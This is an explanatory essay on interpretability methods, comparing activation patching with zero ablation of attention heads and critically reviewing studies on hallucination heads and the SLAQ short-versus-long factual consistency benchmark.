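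Comparing two models is more promising because it solves the problem of alignment. A developer could fine-tune a model to believe that the First Punic War ended in 238 BCE, then replace the outputs of its heads, one at a time, with the original model's. This would find the heads that carry the new date to the answer, which may not be the heads that supplied the old one.

### Patching to find heads, then zeroing them

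Researchers can also use short answers to find important heads, then zero those heads while the model writes longer answers. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, used this method to study why vision-language models accept false statements about an image. For example, a user might ask what the dog is doing in a picture that has no dog, and the model might describe one.

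They gave five models the same image with a misleading question and with a neutral one. The true and false answers were single tokens, and the score was the log-probability of the false answer minus that of the true one. They patched each head's activation from the neutral run into the misleading run and averaged the effects over 256 examples. Some heads had raised the score in the misleading run, favouring the false answer, and others had lowered it.

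They then zeroed the selected heads during generation on 500 new examples. Zeroing the first group reduced hallucination in all five cases, and zeroing the second increased it. Zeroing the same number of random heads, with five different random choices, left the rate close to normal. The effects on generated text were therefore in the direction predicted by patching on one-token answers.

On questions about missing objects, zeroing the first group lowered the rate from 69.0% to 42.9% in InternVL3 but only from 30.5% to 25.9% in Qwen3-VL. Zeroing the same heads also lowered the rate by 3 to 32 percentage points on questions with false claims about an object's attributes or its relation to other objects. These heads seem to reflect a general tendency to accept the claims in a question.

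Zeroing these heads all the time would also harm answers to ordinary questions, so Jiang and colleagues trained a detector and zeroed the heads only when it found a conflict between the question and the image. Accuracy on ordinary questions still fell by 4.7 points in InternVL3 and 6.5 in LLaVA, but by less than 2 in the other three models. They suggest the larger drops may be because the detector makes mistakes or because the heads have other functions in those two models.

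For long factual answers, this is the easiest of these approaches to apply. A researcher could find heads with "The First Punic War ended in" and its partner, then zero them while the model answers the long question. The two steps test slightly different things, because patching measures a head's effect at one or a few positions in a short prompt, while zeroing removes its output at every step of a long text, including where it does something unrelated to the date. If the answer gets worse, the researcher has to check whether the end date is affected more than the other four facts, and more than it is when random heads are zeroed. If the date is still correct, the head may still have supplied it in the short answer.

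For example, Minegishi and colleagues zeroed the heads in Gemma-4-26B that favoured the picture with the matching pattern, and asked the model either to answer directly or to reason in writing first.

| Heads set to zero | Matching picture chosen, direct answer | Matching picture chosen, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The strongest | 86.7% | 100% |
| The three strongest | 50% | 100% |

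Zeroing three heads reduced the accuracy of direct answers to chance, but accuracy recovered fully when the model wrote out its reasoning. Each result comes from 60 judgements on 30 sets of pictures, and there was no control that zeroed random heads. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that written reasoning reaches the answer by a route that doesn't need these heads.

The fall to 50% could have more than one explanation. We might expect a model that had lost its preference for the pattern to choose the picture with familiar shapes, which would have brought the figure down towards 0%. A model that always answered "A" would score 50%, because each set appeared in both orders. The heads may therefore help to turn the choice into a letter, as well as or instead of recognising the pattern. A second experiment suggests that they do more than handle letters. The model had to work out the rule behind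 pairs of coloured grids and write out a new grid, which Minegishi and colleagues scored square by square. Zeroing the three heads reduced accuracy more than zeroing three random heads did, in both this model and a larger one.

When a model reasons in writing, it can recover from a missing component by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. This lets it use components that would have come too early or too late to help with a direct answer. Self-repair within one run is different, because it relies on later components to make up for the missing one. Holding the outputs of the known backup heads fixed therefore wouldn't prevent recovery through written reasoning.

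A model writing a paragraph of facts can also recover without being asked to reason, because it can work out the end date from the start date and length it has already written. A researcher could test for this by zeroing the same heads in two versions of the question, one that asks for the end date first and one that asks for it last. If the model gets the date wrong only when it comes first, the model is probably using the earlier facts to recover in the other version.

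## What precision was lost in a study of short and long factual answers

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used zero ablation to study answers that state several facts. They wanted to know whether a model that correctly answers a factual question asked alone also gets the fact right when the question is one of five, and whether it relies on the same components both times. Zero ablation let them study answers of any wording and length, but it can't show which of those components recall a particular fact.

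### Asking for each fact twice

The test is called SLAQ, for Short-Long Form Alignment for Factual Question Answering. Each of its 600 long questions covers one topic from Wikipedia. The one on the Punic Wars asks when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, who fought them, who Carthage's famous general was, and what he brought to Italy. In separate runs, the model gets each of these five questions on its own, such as "When did the First Punic War occur?"

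Half of the topics come from popular Wikipedia pages and half from obscure ones. All 16 models answered the 3,600 questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers. Its verdicts agreed with a human annotator's on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones.

Most models got 30–50% of the facts right in each format, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions. A fact counts as aligned if the model gets it right in both formats or wrong in both, and alignment was 73–78% for nearly every model. If the two results were independent, a model that got 45% right in short answers and 40% in long ones would have an alignment of only 51%. The results therefore matched more often than chance would predict, but every model got more facts wrong in both formats than right in both, by 1 to 51 percentage points.

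Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that recall gets progressively worse when a model has to handle several requests. The later facts may also be harder, since the language model that wrote the questions set the order of the facts. The short questions can be used to check this, because if position alone caused the drop, accuracy on them should be about the same for first and fifth facts.

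### From an answer to a set of components

To look inside the models, the study used 60 facts for each of four Qwen models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters, 240 in all. Each model had got half of its facts right in both short and long answers, and the other half right in only one of the two. Facts that a model got wrong in both were left out, so "aligned" here means only that both answers were right, while the 73–78% figures also count facts where both were wrong.

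1. They matched each short answer by hand with the corresponding words in the long answer, which took 16 hours.
2. For every token of both answers, they zeroed each attention head and MLP layer in turn and computed its importance.
3. They added components to a set, most important first, until the set recovered at least 90% of the token's original logit.
4. They compared the sets for the short answer with those for the long one.

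The formula for step 2 is

importance of A for token t = [logit(t) − logit(t, with A at zero)] ÷ logit(t)

If "Hannibal" has a logit of 20 and zeroing a head lowers it to 18, the head's importance is 0.1. The paper's background section gives the formula with absolute values, which would also make a component important if zeroing it raised the logit. The paper built each set by adding components in order of their separate effects, and the sets were always enough for the model to produce the original token. The paper calls these sets minimal, but this method doesn't guarantee the smallest set, especially if some components have backups.

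Two of the measures of similarity compare the sets themselves:

containment = shared components ÷ components in the smaller set

intersection over union = shared components ÷ components in either set

Two sets of 100 components that share 48 have a containment of 0.48 and an intersection over union of 48 ÷ 152, or 0.32. The other four measures are correlations between importance scores in the short and long answers. Attention heads and MLP layers each have one correlation calculated from the scores and one from their ranks.

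The short and long answers usually have several tokens each, often in different orders, so the study used optimal transport to decide which tokens to compare. This method finds the pairing with the greatest total similarity. Suppose the short answer is "Rome and Carthage" and the long one contains "Carthage and Rome". The similarities below are invented.

| Short answer | "Carthage" in long answer | "and" in long answer | "Rome" in long answer |
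|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "and" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| "Carthage" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Comparing the words in order gives an average of 0.43. Optimal transport pairs each word with its counterpart and gives 0.60. (When the answers have different numbers of tokens, it can split a token's weight between several partners.)

The method solves the word-order problem without a matched prompt. But it pairs words by the similarity of the components they depend on, without information about meaning, so it could pair "Rome" with an unrelated word. In the example, "and" contributes more to the total than either name does, although it doesn't identify who fought.

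### What they found

| Measure | Facts right both ways | Facts right only one way |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | 0.316 | 0.272 |
| Containment | 0.552 | 0.499 |

All six measures were higher for the facts that the model got right both ways, and the differences were statistically significant. The gap in intersection over union is equivalent to two sets of 100 components sharing 48 instead of 43.

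Obaid ul Islam and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict from the six measures which group a fact belonged to. Its accuracy is 78% in the paper's abstract and introduction but 76% in the section on the experiment. The AUC is likewise 0.85 in one place and 0.81 in the other. The latest version, from January 2026, still has both sets of figures. With 240 facts, the two accuracies differ by about five facts, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion.

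The rank correlation for attention heads had an AUC of 0.83 by itself, so the other five measures seem to have added little or nothing. The classifier gave the ordinary (Pearson) correlation a negative weight, and the paper concludes from this that similar magnitudes predict misalignment. But that correlation, like the other measures, was higher on average for aligned facts. The weight is more likely negative because the measures overlap, so that one corrects for another.

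### Why they used zeros

One of the paper's two reasons for using zeros is computational efficiency. This reason is weak, because patching with one partner needs only one more run per prompt, and the zeroing already took 768 hours of computing time, or more than three hours for each of the 240 facts.

The better reason for using zero ablation is the human work that patching requires. The paper's limitations section describes writing counterfactual prompts for such answers as "challenging and labor-intensive, especially when relevant facts are distributed across multiple tokens". It acknowledges that patching can be more precise, citing Heimersheim and Nanda as well as Zhang and Nanda, although the latter did not test zero ablation. It also argues that zero ablation is adequate for the paper's main aim of showing that a model's internal processing differs when its short and long answers disagree.

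In their limitations section, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues don't explain what the extra precision would have shown. The analysis below is based on the study's formulas and on other research, and they did not report it as a finding.

### What can lower the logit of "Hannibal"

Suppose that zeroing a head lowers the logit of "Hannibal" in the answer to the question about Carthage's general. The head may recall that Hannibal held that position, or it may raise the logits of many generals' names, or it may provide something the model needs to write fluent English or follow the requested format. (The researchers asked for one sentence in the short answers and only the requested information in the long ones.) A head that does any of these things can get a high score.

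The table shows which idealised components each method would detect. The matched prompt is a question about a Roman general whose answer is "Scipio", which is also the alternative answer in the logit difference.

| What the component does | Zeros, raw logit | Zeros, logit difference | Matched prompt, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls that Hannibal was Carthage's general | Yes | Yes | Yes |
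| Raises all generals' names equally | Yes | No | No |
| Supports fluent text or the answer format | Yes | Often | No |

The study used the method in the first column of results. Measuring the difference between the correct answer's score and a rival's, as in the toy example with Rome and Paris, would have excluded components that raise both scores equally, even with zero ablation. Components that support fluent text can still affect this difference, because the components that recall the name may not work without them.

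*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found components of this general kind in real models, using prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. These "relation heads" attend to words like "country" and raise the logits of many countries, whichever landmark the prompt names. Patching the strongest of them didn't reduce performance on average, because they do much the same thing for every landmark. Zeroing them and measuring the raw logit of "Italy" would probably make them look important. One of the heads mattered for both countries and sports, so it could appear in the component sets of two unrelated facts.

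Chughtai and colleagues also found "subject heads", which retrieve facts about the subject even when the question asks for something else. One raised the logit of "basketball" even when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan was from. In a paragraph about the Punic Wars, such heads might raise "Hannibal" or "Carthage" at several points. Two answers could then share components because they have the same topic, rather than because the model recalls a particular fact in the same way. This is only a possibility, since the experiments used short prompts.

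Relation heads are still part of how a model answers. Chughtai and colleagues criticise the original IOI study for explaining how the model picks the right name but not how it comes to produce a name at all. SLAQ's scores include both processes, which is reasonable for a study of everything an answer depends on. But because one number combines them, we can't tell whether short and long answers share the recall of a fact or only the general machinery.

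### How much overlap to expect by chance

The study doesn't compare unrelated facts, such as the short answer about Hannibal and the long answer's words about a theorem in algebra. It also doesn't report the sizes of the component sets. Without either, we can't tell whether an intersection over union of 0.272 is high or low.

If a model has 400 components, a random set of 150 and a random set of 200 will share 75 on average, which gives a containment of 0.50 and an intersection over union of about 0.27. These are almost exactly the values for the facts that models got right only one way. The real sets are not random and may have been much smaller, but the example shows that large sets can overlap this much by chance.

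Some components probably appear in nearly every set. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task. If the Qwen models have a layer like this, zeroing it would lower the logit of almost any token. Treating each MLP layer as one component makes the problem worse, because a layer contains thousands of neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that removing a task's heads and layers was much less specific to that task than removing its neurons.

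### An arbitrary threshold

A single logit has no natural zero point, so 90% of a logit has no fixed meaning. If "Hannibal" has a logit of 20, the set of components has to bring it back to 18. Adding 10 to every logit changes none of the model's probabilities, but it raises this logit to 30 and the target to 27, which is equivalent to 17 on the original scale. Fewer components may be enough to reach that target, so the same model could have smaller sets and a different overlap.

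The correlations don't have this problem. Adding 10 to every logit shrinks all of a token's importance scores by the same factor, so their order and correlations stay the same. The strongest predictor in the study, the rank correlation for attention heads, is therefore also one of its more robust measures.

A researcher could use the token's log-probability to avoid the arbitrary threshold without needing a matched prompt, since log-probability doesn't change when all the logits rise by the same amount. But this wouldn't separate the recall of "Hannibal" from a general tendency to name generals. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that log-probability can stop rising once the answer's probability is close to 1.

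### Differences between the two groups of facts

When a model gets a fact right both ways, its two answers usually contain the same key word. When it gets the fact right only one way, one answer might have "Hannibal" and the other "Hasdrubal". Some components may be important because they help to produce a particular word, whatever led the model to choose it. The sets could then overlap more for aligned facts simply because the words are the same. (If the researchers scored "Hannibal" in both answers, they were measuring support for a word that the model didn't write in one of them.)

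This also limits the practical use of the classifier, which the paper presents as a possible way to predict inconsistent answers. The sample excludes facts that the model got wrong in both the short and long answers, so checking whether the two answers agree would sort nearly all the remaining facts correctly. The classifier's accuracy of 76% or 78% is evidence that the internal measures carry some information about agreement, but comparing the answers would be easier and more accurate.

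The groups may also differ in other ways. Models make more mistakes on facts that come late in a long answer, so the facts they got right in only one format probably include more of these. The model may use different components for late facts because it has more preceding text to process. One group could also have more obscure topics and longer answers. Comparing facts of the same type at the same position would remove some of these differences.

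### What the comparison still shows

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues treated both groups of facts the same way, which protects their main result from some of these problems. If zeroing a layer damages every answer, that layer will appear in the sets for both groups and raise the overlap in both, so it can't easily explain why one group has more overlap than the other. The same is true of heads that raise all names or all dates.

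The gap is therefore good evidence that, when these models get a fact right both ways, the two answers depend on somewhat more similar heads and layers. This result is useful, required no matched prompts, and fits the paper's stated aim of showing a difference rather than locating the components behind it.

The paper goes further and concludes that inconsistent answers activate different mechanisms. Even for facts that a model got right only one way, the sets shared about half of the smaller set's components, compared with 55% for the other facts, which is a modest difference in degree. The study also doesn't show that the difference in components causes the wrong answers. A model about to give a wrong name may depend on different components because it is producing a different word.

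### A feasible check

Comparing unrelated facts would be the easiest addition, because the researchers already have the component sets. For each model, they could take the 30 facts it got right in both forms and compare the set for each short answer with the sets for the other 29 long answers, which gives 870 mismatched pairs. If these pairs had an intersection over union of 0.25, most of the overlap in the main results would come from general-purpose components, whereas at 0.10 much more of it would be specific to the topic or the fact. It would help to compare names with names and dates with dates, because a low figure might otherwise only show that the two kinds of answer use different heads.

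The other check is to run both methods on a subset of the short questions, where matched prompts are much easier to write. WueNLP, the University of Würzburg research group behind SLAQ, has posted the data online. The 3,000 short questions include 1,071 about entities, a category that includes both dates and names. Zhang and Nanda used each prompt of their 145 pairs in both roles, so about 100 pairs seems a realistic target.

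A researcher could pair "When did the First Punic War occur?" with "When did the Second Punic War occur?" and start both answers with "It took place from", so that the next token is part of "264" or "218". If the model splits numbers into digits, the researcher would also supply the shared "2" and compare the logits of "6" and "1".

Each component would then get four scores on the same prompts.

| Replacement | Raw logit of the right answer | Logit difference |
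|---|---|---|
| Zeros | The score closest to SLAQ's | Shows the effect of naming a rival |
| Activation from the matched prompt | Shows the effect of changing the replacement | The usual patching score |

Comparing the rankings would show how much of any disagreement comes from zero ablation and how much from the lack of a rival answer. Both scores come from the same runs, so the second adds no computing time. For 100 pairs and a model with 500 components, the experiment would take about 200,000 runs on short prompts. That is roughly 12 minutes on one GPU at the speed Gong and colleagues reported for a model with 8 billion parameters.

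A rank correlation near 0.9, well above the 0.590 that Li and Janson found on the IOI task, would suggest that little precision was lost by using zero ablation, at least for short answers about names and dates. A low correlation wouldn't prove that the zero ablation results were wrong, because patching is supposed to leave out components such as relation heads. The researcher would need to look at the components that rank highly only under zero ablation, and check whether they are equally important for other dates.

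This check would produce a list of heads that distinguish one war's dates from another's, and the researcher could then zero those heads while the model answers the long question. The check does not directly cover the long answers, or the definitions, properties and similar facts that make up most of SLAQ.
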